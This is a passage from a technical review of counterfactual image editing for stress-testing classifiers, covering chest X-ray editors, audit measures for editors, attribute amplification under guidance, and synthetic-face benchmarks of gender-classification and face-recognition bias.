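A mask doesn't help when the suspected cause is the make of the X-ray machine, which affects contrast and sharpness across the whole image. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that takes the scanner or the patient's recorded sex as a separate input. To edit an image, they infer the information about it that this input doesn't cover, change only the input, and generate the image again.

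The group trained nine classifiers on images from each of two scanners. They then checked the predictions from the edited images against real X-rays from the other scanner, matched by age and by how many patients had pneumonia. Performance fell on real images from one scanner and rose on those from the other. The edited images correctly predicted both directions, but simple changes to brightness or sharpness did not predict both. Across all 18 classifiers, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93 for the edited images and 0.30 for the best simple change.

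That correlation makes the test look more precise than it is. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.49. A test that predicted both directions correctly but ordered the nine classifiers in each group at random would score about 0.53, since 81 of the 153 pairs contain one classifier from each group. The test predicted whether a change of scanner would help or hurt, but there is little evidence that it could pick the most robust of nine similar classifiers.

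Stammel and colleagues warn that changing recorded sex may still change other features associated with it, so the result can't be attributed to sex alone. They list evaluation by radiologists as future work.

### When the generator adds a second disease

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) object that RadEdit is hard to use on a large scale because somebody has to mark a region on every image. Their editor needs only a prompt to add one disease to a normal X-ray. A radiologist and a radiologist in training examined 800 edited images without knowing the prompts and found 93% realistic. Six of the eight diseases were each present in 89% to 99% of the images edited to show them.

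They also found enlarged hearts that the edits weren't meant to add. These appeared in 92% of the images with added edema, which makes medical sense because heart trouble often causes edema. But they also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases.

The group then tested four chest X-ray models and found that adding one disease raised the predicted probability of the others. They conclude that the models probably treat any disease as evidence for the rest. But when the heart in an edited image really is enlarged, a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct. The shared correlation that could hide a fault in the drain test could therefore make the models look faulty here. This correlation can't easily explain every result, because the group reports median changes and, for most diseases, most of the images had no enlarged heart. They also compare the models' scores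 with how often the readers saw each disease. A stricter test would use only images in which the readers found the requested disease and nothing else.

Two of the models predicted more edema whatever disease the editor had added. The models may be using a shortcut, or the editor may leave a faint haze that looks like fluid. For each patient, the group compared the original X-ray with six edited ones, but none of the six was a reconstruction control. Running the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would help separate the two explanations.

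*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used Nano Banana, a general image editor, to remove letters and side markers from 100 X-rays with pneumonia and 100 normal ones. A pneumonia classifier separated the two groups about equally well before and after the edits (AUROC 0.965 and 0.967). This is consistent with the COVID-19 result, because this classifier's training images all came from one collection, where markers were less likely to be associated with the disease.

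In a second test, Peng and colleagues added a small calcified granuloma, a harmless-looking white spot, to the normal X-rays only. The AUROC fell to 0.957, and the classifier's average probability for "normal" on those images fell from 75.4% to 72.1%. The spot may have caused these drops, but the editor may have too, because only the normal images went through it and any trace it left would also have distinguished them from the pneumonia images. A reconstruction control for both groups would have shown how much of the drop the editor caused.

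## Chest X-rays, brain scans and faces: measuring what else an edit changed

Two readers found the unrequested enlarged hearts by looking at 800 edited X-rays. It takes less work to audit the editor by computer before using its images in a test. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derived three measures for this from Pearl's theory of causation, in which any correct answer to "what would this have looked like if...?" must satisfy certain rules. The measures show how far an editor departs from those rules, and none of them needs a true "after" picture, which usually doesn't exist.

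### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Let $F(x, a, a^*)$ be the picture an editor returns for image $x$, whose attributes are now $a$ and should become $a^*$. Let $d$ be the average difference between two images, pixel by pixel, and let $C_k$ be a checker, a program that reads attribute $k$ from an image. Then

$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\ F(x, a, a)\big),$$

$$\text{effectiveness}_k = \Pr\big(C_k(F(x, a, a^*)) = a^*_k\big),$$

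$$\text{reversibility} = d\big(x,\ F(F(x, a, a^*), a^*, a)\big).$$

Composition is how much an edit alters the image when no change was requested, and it should be 0. Effectiveness is the share of edits after which the checker detects the requested value or, for a continuous attribute, the average error. Reversibility is the distance between the original image and the result of making an edit and then undoing it.

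Composition uses the same kind of pass as the reconstruction control, but it compares pixels instead of the tested model's answers. A test that uses generated images also needs the control, because a negligible pixel difference can still change the model's answer.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the measures on handwritten digits in random colours, where the edit was to change the digit. They included two deliberately useless editors, one that returned its input unchanged and one that ignored its input and drew a new digit.

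| Editor | Composition | Right digit after the edit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the input | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| Adversarial network | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

The editor that does nothing gets a perfect score on two of the three measures. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes from such cases that the measures can show one editor is better than another only if it leads on all three. Neither of the two real editors in the table leads on all three.

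Repeating an edit reveals damage that builds up gradually. After ten rounds of an edit meant to change nothing, the distance between the autoencoder's output and the original image had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, almost as far as a new digit generated from scratch.

Keeping more of the original also makes an edit harder to carry out. One generator of small face pictures let the group choose how much information to carry over from the photograph. When they carried over all of it, composition was 3.7 and the F1 score for changing a smile was 0.85. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.) When they carried over less, F1 rose to 0.93, but composition worsened to 20.9.

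### Good scores with the drain missing

An editor that removes the chest drain whenever it removes signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) could do well on all three measures. It returns the X-ray intact when asked for no change, the checker detects no pneumothorax after the edit, and undoing the edit may bring back both the pneumothorax and the drain. The fault shows up only if somebody has listed the drain as an attribute and checks for it after editing the lung.

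Monteiro and colleagues measured how large such a fault can be by giving each digit its own typical hue and training the editors on those images. One autoencoder still produced the right digit 98.9% of the time, but the hue, which should have stayed the same, was off by 10.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When the training colours were random, the error was 1.3 points. Giving a random hue to just 1% of the training digits reduced the 10.4-point error to 2.7, and showing the rarer combinations more often during training reduced it to 2.2. X-rays are much harder to model than digits, but adding a few patients who break the pattern may improve an editor more than adding many who follow it.

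*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter check: changing two attributes one after the other and comparing the result with changing both at once. If the images differ, at least one of the edits depends on something it shouldn't.

Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of reversibility. It assumes that the change loses no information, and nobody can be sure of that for real images. Shaving off a beard, for example, does lose information. If an editor can restore exactly the same beard, it must have left some trace of it in the shaved face, and a classifier might respond to that trace.

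### Attribute amplification

Edits can also exaggerate features that should stay as they are. If an editor removes pneumonia from a man's X-ray and his chest comes out more typically male than before, it has amplified his sex. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace one form of this to guidance. At guidance strength $\omega$, the generator favours pictures according to

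$$p^{\omega}(x_t \mid c) \propto p(x_t)\, p(c \mid x_t)^{\omega},$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image and $c$ encodes all the attributes together. The exponent therefore applies to the patient's sex as much as to the pneumonia.

Suppose two candidate pictures are equally good except that the anatomy looks male with probability 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other. Without extra guidance ($\omega = 1$), the generator is 1.5 times as likely to produce the second. This factor rises to 3.4 at $\omega = 3$ and to 21 at the usual setting of 7.5.

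Xia and colleagues' remedy, which they first called decoupled classifier-free guidance, divides the attributes into groups and gives each group its own strength:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \sum_{m} \omega_m \big[\varepsilon(x_t, c^{(m)}) - \varepsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$ is the noise estimate without any attributes, and $c^{(m)}$ contains only the attributes in group $m$, with the others blanked out. A user can then guide strongly towards "no pneumonia" and only weakly towards "male". This needs no retraining if the generator already takes each attribute as a separate input. Xia and colleagues report fewer unwanted changes and better reversibility on natural and medical images.

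The formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image at every step. The researchers call this a mild assumption, but it fails for drains and collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). At the first step the image is almost pure noise and reveals nothing about the patient, so the attributes can be independent given the image only if they are independent in the training data. When they are correlated, an estimate based on "no pneumothorax" alone, with the drain attribute left blank, also pushes the image towards a chest without a drain, because most training X-rays without a pneumothorax have no drain. The separate term for "drain present" pushes the other way, and which effect is larger depends on the strengths the user has chosen.

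Guidance is one cause of attribute amplification, and fine-tuning is another. Tian Xia and others introduced the term in *Mitigating Attribute Amplification in Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), where the amplification came from a fine-tuning step used in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023). That step adjusts a generator using predictors that estimate the attributes from its images. If it rewards the generator for making every attribute unmistakable, a slightly ambiguous feature that nobody asked to change will become clear. The target could instead be the predictor's score on the original image, so that an ambiguous feature stays ambiguous.

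Amplification can hide a real attribute effect by exaggerating the labelled object, which the edit should leave unchanged. If adding a flower also makes the fly look more typical, the classifier will recognise the fly more easily, and the flower will seem less harmful than it is. Running the reconstruction control at the same guidance strength should cancel much of this bias, because the control then exaggerates the fly too, but a control tuned to reproduce the original photograph, like the one in the dog sled tests, doesn't correct for it.

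In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapt large pretrained generators to chest X-rays, because annotated X-rays are scarce. They report better scores than existing methods on measures of this kind across three datasets, with edits confined to small regions. They also use the edited images to detect a classifier's reliance on a shortcut and then to reduce it.

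### Faces and brain scans

*Causal-Adapter* examines how well text-guided editors change one attribute at a time. On celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, whether null-text inversion, the method behind the dog sled edits, worked depended on the exact wording. With one description of the original photograph, "old" failed and "aged" worked, and with another it was the reverse. A method that learns a new word for each attribute could add beards to women, which null-text inversion could not, but it often changed the background as well. On brain scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's study, neither method could enlarge the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) by a chosen amount. These findings come from example pictures, so they don't measure how often such failures occur.

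The proposed fix leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and trains an add-on network that takes the attributes as numbers. The plain version adds them directly to the image's latent. The full version feeds them in through the prompt, with one learned token per attribute, and uses a training penalty to push the tokens for different attributes apart. The table compares the two versions on 400 faces, using F1 scores out of 100 from checkers trained on CelebA.

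| Edit | What should be true afterwards | Plain version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | age has changed | 38.2 | 58.8 |
| Beard | beard has changed | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| Beard | gender is the same | 59.7 | 74.5 |
| Baldness | gender is the same | 77.8 | 91.1 |
| Baldness | age is the same | 73.9 | 89.4 |

The full version of the add-on was better than its plain version at making the requested change and at leaving other attributes alone, while the realism of the images hardly changed. This comparison does not measure improvement over an ordinary text-guided editor.

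These F1 scores can't reveal amplification, and may even reward it. When the researchers raised the guidance strength from 1 to 5 in the full version, the score for keeping the same age after a baldness edit rose from 73.6 to 91.4, and the score for keeping the same gender rose from 81.5 to 93.5. Part of that rise may be real protection of the face. But a stronger push towards every attribute, the unchanged ones included, also makes each of them easier for a checker to recognise. Realism got worse over the same range. A better measure is the change in the checker's probability for the label the image already had:

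$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_k(F(x_i, a, a^*)) - p_k(x_i)\big].$$

A value near 0 is good, a positive value suggests amplification, and a negative value means that the edit has weakened the feature.

Tests of whether an edit can be reversed also need a baseline, which is the generator's error when it reproduces an image without editing it. On larger CelebA photographs, changing whether a person wore glasses and then changing it back left a distance of 0.185 from the original with the generator from *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* and 0.049 with the new add-on. With no edit, the distances were 0.130 and 0.010, so most of the older generator's apparent failure to undo the edit was ordinary reconstruction error.

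On the brain scans, an edit to brain volume left an average error of 0.03 in ventricle size, compared with 0.06 for the best earlier generator, though both missed the requested brain volume by 0.09. The add-on can also pass changes along a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others, so that a change in age also changes the brain. After a brain-volume edit, the published errors for ventricle size are nearly the same with the right graph (0.030), a wrong one (0.032) and none (0.028), although the researchers describe clear differences in the pictures. This is possibly because each version's error was measured against its own target. The error would then show how closely the editor reached the value it was given, not whether that value was right.

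### Current instruction editors

The same work compares the add-on with three newer editors that follow written instructions. The table gives the percentage of faces that satisfied each condition according to a classifier. The last column gives the average LPIPS over the four edits. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical.

| | Causal-Adapter | Qwen-Image-Edit | Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | Nano Banana 2 |
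|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age edit: age changed | 72 | 62 | 34 | 44 |
| Gender edit: gender changed | 100 | 90 | 46 | 68 |
| Beard edit: beard changed | 80 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| Baldness edit: baldness changed | 40 | 94 | 76 | 94 |
| Beard edit: gender the same | 48 | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| Baldness edit: age the same | 70 | 56 | 60 | 66 |
| Average LPIPS from the original | 0.066 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.075 |

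All the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each edit was tested on 50 faces. If so, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and many of the differences between editors could be due to chance.

Qwen-Image-Edit altered the pictures about twice as much as the others. Flux.1-Kontext-Dev altered them least on the gender edit, with an LPIPS of 0.048, but it succeeded at that edit less than half the time. Part of its good preservation score comes from returning pictures without making the requested change, so preservation is best compared only among successful edits.

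The comparison also favours the add-on, which had trained on 162,770 CelebA faces with these labels, while the others had only a written instruction. In CelebA, "old" means whatever the annotators marked as not young, so an editor that ages a face convincingly by another standard can fail the check. Despite this advantage, the add-on was much worse than the others at changing baldness.

### Bearded women and the checker

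After a beard edit, the classifier found the original gender in only 36% to 50% of the faces, whichever editor had made them. The editors may have made the women's faces more masculine, as the plain version of the add-on visibly did in one example. But the classifier may also be wrong, because if it learned gender from CelebA, where the people with beards are men, it may label any bearded face male. If half of the 50 faces were women and every woman received a beard, such a classifier would score about 50% even if the edits changed nothing but the beard.

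A generated test produces combinations that are rare in real data, and a checker trained on real data is least reliable on those. Monteiro and colleagues measured this effect with their coloured digits. A checker trained on random colours read 99.2% of digits correctly, while one trained on digits with typical hues read only 90.7%. Showing the second checker the rare combinations more often raised its accuracy to 96.7%. The ranking of the editors hardly changed, so the checker's error matters less for choosing an editor than for measuring an attribute effect of a few points, which is smaller than the error itself. Resampling also requires some examples of the rare combination, and CelebA has few bearded women, if any. Testing the gender checker on photographs of women wearing false beards would be a simple way to find out how often it is wrong.

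The circularity is worse if a classifier also helped train the editor. The generator with the predictor-based fine-tuning step beat Causal-Adapter on the age edit (65.4 against 58.5) and on keeping the same gender after a beard edit (99.4 against 74.5). But its pictures were less realistic, and *Causal-Adapter* attributes their visible artifacts to that step. A generator trained to score well on one classifier will probably score well on another with similar training, whether or not a person would see the requested change.

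### Automatic filtering in SafeFix

Checkers can also discard bad edits one by one. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to do this when making training images to repair a classifier. One of their classifiers, which decides whether a person in a CelebA photograph is wearing lipstick, was right on 90.7% of all validation images but on only 89.0% of those showing people with red hair, who make up 3% of the training set.

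The program extracts the soft outlines of a training photograph and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new picture that follows them, with a prompt for red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. A vision-language model then answers one yes-or-no question about each requested attribute and one about the lipstick. The program keeps the picture only if the requested attributes are present and the lipstick label is still correct.

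These questions can catch a failed edit, such as one that turned the background red and left the hair unchanged, but they can't detect when a successful edit also changes the person's age or sex, because none of them covers those attributes. For a generated test, the list should include every attribute likely to accompany the named one.

The filter's reliability is also uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL accepted about 80% of the sad expressions, while another model, LLaVA-v1.5, accepted more than 95%. If the two models judged similar pictures, they disagreed about at least one in seven. Xu and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-VL for most of their work, partly because it is stricter. They sometimes call these pass rates "accuracy", but the rates measure how often the model accepted an image, not how often it was right to do so.

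The label check has a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-VL confirmed the lipstick label for more than 98% of the pictures, but outlines show the shape of a mouth better than its colour, and the published example prompt doesn't mention lipstick. Xu and colleagues note that the label correlates with gender. A model that predicted "lipstick" from a feminine face would confirm most labels without using the lips, and the classifier under repair may do the same.

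Filtering the pictures added for repair raised the lipstick classifier's accuracy slightly, from 91.35% to 91.69% with 1,000 pictures and from 91.32% to 91.38% with 5,000. The second gain, 0.06 percentage points, means 12 more of the 20,000 validation images were classified correctly. Training can still work with some bad pictures, but each wrong label in a generated test can count directly as an error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline can inherit and amplify the biases of both the generator and the filter.

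A filter that shares the editor's correlation can make a test worse than having no filter. Suppose 100 edits remove a collapsed lung, and 60 of them also remove the drain. A filter that treats drains as a sign of a collapsed lung passes all 60, but wrongly rejects 30 of the 40 good edits because the drain is still visible. Of the 70 images left, 60 (86%) have lost the drain, up from 60% before filtering, so a classifier that responds only to drains would now score 86%.

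Masks avoid this because they protect a region without having to recognise what is in it, and human raters can be asked about features that no checker covers. Where neither is practical, a tester can measure the checker's mistakes on real images of the rare combination and correct for them. Let $s$ be the share of real drains that the checker finds in patients without a pneumothorax, $f$ the share of such patients without a drain in whom it reports one anyway, and $r$ the share of edited images in which it reports a drain. If the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on edited images, the share that really kept the drain is

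$$q_{\text{kept}} = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

With invented values of $r = 0.80$, $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, the corrected rate is 0.75/0.85, or 88%. This correction needs far fewer real images than a full test would, but the 16 real drain cases in the CANDID-PTX test set would be too few. If the checker detected 14 of the 16 drains, its true detection rate could be from about 62% to 98%.

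## Synthetic faces: separating skin tone from other features

In collections of face photographs, skin tone varies together with hair length, age, pose and lighting, so any of these features could be responsible when a model makes more errors on one group than on another. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. Their test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains portraits of members of six national parliaments in Africa and Scandinavia. The programs made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. But almost none of the light-skinned women in these portraits have short hair, and very few of the men have long hair, so hair length could also explain the difference.

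Suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women for men, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the dark-skinned women in a test set and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates will be 8.4% and 2.8%. The rate is three times as high for dark-skinned women, but changing the skin tone in their pictures would not prevent any of the errors.

Muthukumar and others had recoloured the skin in photographs of real people, but found it too laborious to edit hair length. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated faces instead so they could vary skin tone, hair length and gender separately. They also had people rate every picture, whereas the audits in the previous section relied mostly on automatic checkers.

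### Finding a direction for each attribute

The generator was StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to generate images alongside a second network that learns to tell those images from real photographs. StyleGAN2 turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector $z$, into a realistic face in a single pass. Moving $z$ in a straight line often changes mainly one attribute, so the group had to find the right direction for each attribute.

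They generated 5,000 random faces, paid people to rate them, and fitted a linear model for each attribute $j$:

$$s_j(z) = n_j \cdot z + b_j.$$

Here $s_j$ is the predicted score, with 0 as the neutral point, and $n_j$ is the direction in which that score rises fastest. The group generally avoided using a face classifier to supply the labels, though it would have cost almost nothing, because a classifier that mistakes short hair for masculinity would introduce the same error into the directions.

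Even with human ratings, the directions overlapped. Moving a face towards shorter hair also made it look more masculine. The group therefore replaced each $n_j$ with a new direction $v_j$ at right angles to all the other attributes' $n_k$. Moving a distance $t$ along $v_j$ then changes the predicted score of attribute $k$ by $t\,(n_k \cdot v_j) = 0$. With only two attributes, and vectors of length 1, the corrected direction for hair would be

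$$v_{\text{hair}} = n_{\text{hair}} - (n_{\text{hair}} \cdot n_{\text{gender}})\,n_{\text{gender}}.$$

In the published examples, the corrected edits shorten the hair without making the face look more masculine. The skin tone direction hardly needed correcting. But the calculation holds constant only the predicted scores of the listed attributes. Other features can still change if the linear model predicts them badly or if they are missing from the list.

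### A thousand sets of eight faces

To make a matched set of faces, which the group calls a transect, the program starts from a random latent vector. It moves this to a nearby point $z_0$ where the predicted scores for skin tone, hair length and gender are all neutral. From there it steps to

$$z = z_0 + \sum_k \frac{c_k}{n_k \cdot v_k}\,v_k,$$

where each $v_k$ has length 1 and $c_k$ is the score that the face should have on attribute $k$. Two values for each of the three attributes give eight faces, all from the same starting point. The group made 1,000 such sets.

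Five people then rated each face on seven attributes (gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smiling) and on how fake it looked. Collecting all 520,000 ratings, including those for the first 5,000 faces, took about ten hours and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents per rating. For most attributes, the typical spread between raters was only about a tenth of the scale.

The group discarded faces that looked fake and those whose gender, skin tone or hair length the raters placed near the middle of the scale. They also removed children and teenagers, because the parliamentary portraits show only adults. This left 5,335 of the 8,000 faces and broke up many of the sets of eight. The published analysis compares groups of faces instead of members of the same set, so other differences between the starting faces no longer cancel exactly, as they would in a paired comparison.

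### Ratings as a correction

The raters also decide the correct answer. If the generator was supposed to draw a woman but the raters saw a man, the correct answer is "male", so a failed edit doesn't automatically count as a classifier error.

The ratings also help to correct for side changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well. If long hair makes the classifier more likely to answer "female" and a beard makes it less likely, a plain comparison of short-haired and long-haired men could show no difference. To separate such effects, the group fitted a logistic regression:

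$$\log \frac{\Pr(e = 1)}{\Pr(e = 0)} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

As before, $e$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong. Each $x_j$ is 1 if the raters put the face in category $j$, such as "beard" or "short hair", and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how the log odds of an error change with that category while the other ratings stay the same.

The group says this reading holds only if the effects add up as the formula assumes and the list includes every relevant attribute but no consequence of the attribute under study. They acknowledge that the effects don't simply add up. For example, the gap between the sexes is fairly steady among adults up to middle age but different among children, teenagers and older people.

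### Hair and beards mattered more than skin tone

The group trained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection designed to be better balanced. On the parliamentary portraits, both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the generated faces, skin tone made no consistent difference. For example, the error rate for long-haired women was about the same with light and dark skin. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair, while hair length hardly mattered for men.

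In the regression, facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and makeup. Age also mattered, and skin tone had the smallest coefficients. Balakrishnan and colleagues plot the coefficients on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5 without printing the values. A coefficient of 1 would multiply the odds of an error by about 2.7, raising a 5% error rate to 12.5%. "Female" and "male" have separate coefficients, so the effect of changing one to the other is the difference between their coefficients.

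Part of the gender effect may come from the cut-off that turns the classifier's score into an answer. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, most errors were on women. A cut-off of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. Engineers can change the cut-off without collecting new pictures.

The group recommends adding more long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, and more children and teenagers, to the training data. The portraits alone might suggest adding more dark-skinned women instead. The recommendation is a reasonable inference from the regression, but the group didn't retrain the classifiers to check it.

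### Could the test have missed an effect of skin tone?

The generator tended to add earrings when it changed a dark-skinned man into a woman. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so earrings are not in the regression. A classifier that associates earrings with women would do unusually well on these faces, which could hide the effect that the study looked for and didn't find. Having five people rate the remaining 5,335 faces for earrings would cost about $320 at the rates the researchers paid.

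The African and Scandinavian parliamentarians in the original comparison may differ in facial features as well as skin tone, but the edit aims to change only skin tone. StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs of mostly Caucasian-looking people, and nobody knows which faces it can't generate. A near-zero effect of skin tone in its images therefore doesn't rule out errors caused by other features that differ between these populations. The researchers also didn't test the three commercial programs on the generated faces.

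Realism matters less here than with edited photographs, because every face in the comparison comes from the same generator, so artifacts they all share cancel out. Raters judged fewer than 10% of the faces to be fake or probably fake, and the group removed the worst. But the classifiers made at least as many errors on the generated faces as on the portraits. The group takes this as a sign that the faces are challenging enough, but some of the extra errors could also come from artifacts too faint for people to see, a danger the group mentions. If such artifacts are more common on dark skin, they would bias the comparison.

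### Perceived gender

A generated face belongs to nobody, so it has no true gender, age or ethnicity. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they instead measure what a casual observer would report, and note that people have no trouble calling Michelangelo's *David* male. What an observer would report is also a fair description of what a gender classifier learns to predict. They acknowledge that gender identity has more than one dimension, but say their raters could not reliably report more than a position between male and female.

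This solution hides any mistake that the raters share with the classifier. If the generator draws a short-haired woman and both the raters and the classifier label her a man, the test counts the classifier's answer as correct. The same answer would count as an error on a parliamentary portrait, because the person's gender is on record. Discarding ambiguous faces removes more of these cases, so the study provides little evidence about people whose appearance isn't clearly male or female, although classifiers probably fail on them most often.

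### Face recognition without real identities

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to face verification, in which software decides whether two pictures show the same person. Generated faces have no recorded identities, so people must also judge which pictures show the same person.

They used EG3D, a GAN that lets the user set the angle of the head precisely. To find directions for race and gender, they labelled 100,000 generated faces with a public classifier, a shortcut the 2020 study had avoided. From 1,000 starting points, a human annotator chose 300 that gave realistic faces of the intended race and gender. A program then picked the 100 whose face shapes differed most from one another.

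Each starting point produced six faces, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). The group made 16 further versions of each face by changing the pose, lighting, expression or age. They whited out everything except the head so that neither people nor software could use the background. Pairing each face with its own versions gave 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person. Pairing each face with the versions of three other faces of the same race and gender gave 36,000 pairs meant to show different people.

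Nine people judged each pair of faces on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. A pair counted as the same person if the average was at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (same) to 1 (different). So if making a face look older led the judges to see a different person, software that answered "different" was counted as correct.

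The three models under test were research systems, all trained on large sets of real photographs. Each turns a picture into a list of numbers $f$ and measures how similar two pictures are by

$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{f_A \cdot f_B}{\lVert f_A \rVert\,\lVert f_B \rVert}.$$

The software reports a match if the similarity between two face images exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches (two people accepted as one) but more false non-matches (one person rejected as two). Liang and colleagues therefore plot the two error rates against each other for each group of faces, without giving one overall effect size.

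All three models generally did best on White faces. When the pose changed, one model was much worse on Black women than on the other groups. When age changed, all three were worst on Black men. Differences between groups were smaller when the lighting changed. Differences between men and women were less consistent than differences between races. Pose and expression affected the models more than age and lighting did.

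This is consistent with the finding that skin tone hardly affects gender classification, because both the task and the edit are different. A direction learned from race labels can change the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth along with the skin, so the study shows an effect of apparent race as a whole, and we can't attribute it to skin tone.

### When raters supply the identities

People generally recognise faces from their own ethnic group better than faces from other groups. Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. If most raters had trouble telling East Asian faces apart, they might label two different faces as the same person, and the test would then count a false non-match against a model that correctly told them apart.

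The group replies that the ratings looked much the same for all six kinds of face. This is weak reassurance because similar ratings don't show that the raters were equally accurate, and the synthetic faces have no true identities to check them against. The group suggests a better test, which is to give raters the same task with photographs of real people, whose identities are known.

A five-step scale may also be too coarse to detect a fault in the generator. If EG3D drew Black faces with less variety than White ones, two different Black faces would give more similar lists of numbers, and the software would make more false matches. But raters could still choose "likely different" for nearly every pair, so their scores would not reveal the lack of variety. Choosing starting points with different face shapes reduces this risk but doesn't ensure variety in skin texture or hair.

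The scores for individual pairs are also uncertain. The median spread between the nine raters was about 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which the group calls good consistency, although it is more than one step. An average of nine such scores has a margin of roughly 0.1 either way, enough to move many borderline pairs across the cut-off. The overall pattern stayed the same with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4, so borderline pairs probably don't explain the pattern. Removing the hair also gave similar results, which makes it less likely that raters were just matching hairstyles.

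Liang and colleagues recommend comparing GANs with diffusion models to see which changes an attribute more precisely. Images from newer generators still need the human ratings. With the bearded faces in the previous section, nobody could tell from a classifier's answers whether the instruction editors or the classifier had made the error.

### Ranking attributes that a user names

Collecting half a million ratings is a lot of work if the user only wants to know which attributes to examine. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ratings with CLIP. The user types a list of attributes, such as eyeglasses. For each one, the program compares CLIP's encodings of "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face", then converts the difference into a direction for a StyleGAN generator.

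For each face and attribute, the program searches for the edit strength, positive or negative, that moves the model's answer furthest from the original. Limits on the strength and penalties for altering the image's structure restrain the search. Another penalty uses CLIP to keep the correct answer the same, so that a test of an eyeglasses classifier doesn't simply add or remove glasses. The sensitivity score for attribute $i$ is

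$$h_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lvert f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i) \big\rvert,$$

where $f$ is the model's predicted probability, $x$ is the original generated face and $\hat{x}_i$ is the edited one.

A classifier that separates cats from dogs was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are common in cats and rare in dogs. An eyeglasses classifier was sensitive to bushy eyebrows. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because eyebrows and glasses occupy nearly the same part of the face.

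The score measures a change in probability, which may leave the answer right, and it uses the most damaging edit within the limits instead of a typical one, so it is not an attribute effect. Luo and colleagues provide evidence that the difference can be large. Retraining an age classifier on edited faces that combined several attributes removed nearly all its measured sensitivity but almost none of its errors on real photographs. The share of such edits on which the classifier kept its original answer rose from 19.5% to 97.4%, while its accuracy on real CelebA photographs rose only from 86.10% to 86.29%.

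CLIP both creates the edits and checks them, so a confusion in CLIP can go unnoticed. Luo and colleagues also used CLIP to measure unwanted changes, and they say they presume it is unbiased. When they tested a classifier trained to associate youth with bangs, their program correctly ranked bangs as the attribute the classifier was most sensitive to. An older generator trained on labelled attributes also ranked bangs first but gave the other attributes lower scores. They think the older generator's edits were probably better separated, in which case some of the sensitivity their own program assigns to the other attributes comes from unintended changes. The ranking is useful for choosing what to test next, but researchers still have to measure the errors.

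### Should hair turn grey when a face gets older?

Anyone who edits a face to look older has to decide whether to let the hair turn grey. Dash and colleagues argue that a test for bias should include such effects of one attribute on others. They give the example of a medical scan in which the patient's age affects the relative size of the organs. Changing the apparent age without changing the organs would produce an unrealistic patient.

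Their method, ImageCFGen, requires the user to draw a causal graph of the attributes. They assume that age affects whether a person has grey hair, a receding hairline or eyeglasses, and they estimate the strength of each link from labelled photographs. The program infers a latent vector from the original picture, changes the age, updates the three dependent attributes, and generates a new face from the same latent vector. When they made young faces older in this way, an attractiveness classifier gave the faces lower scores.

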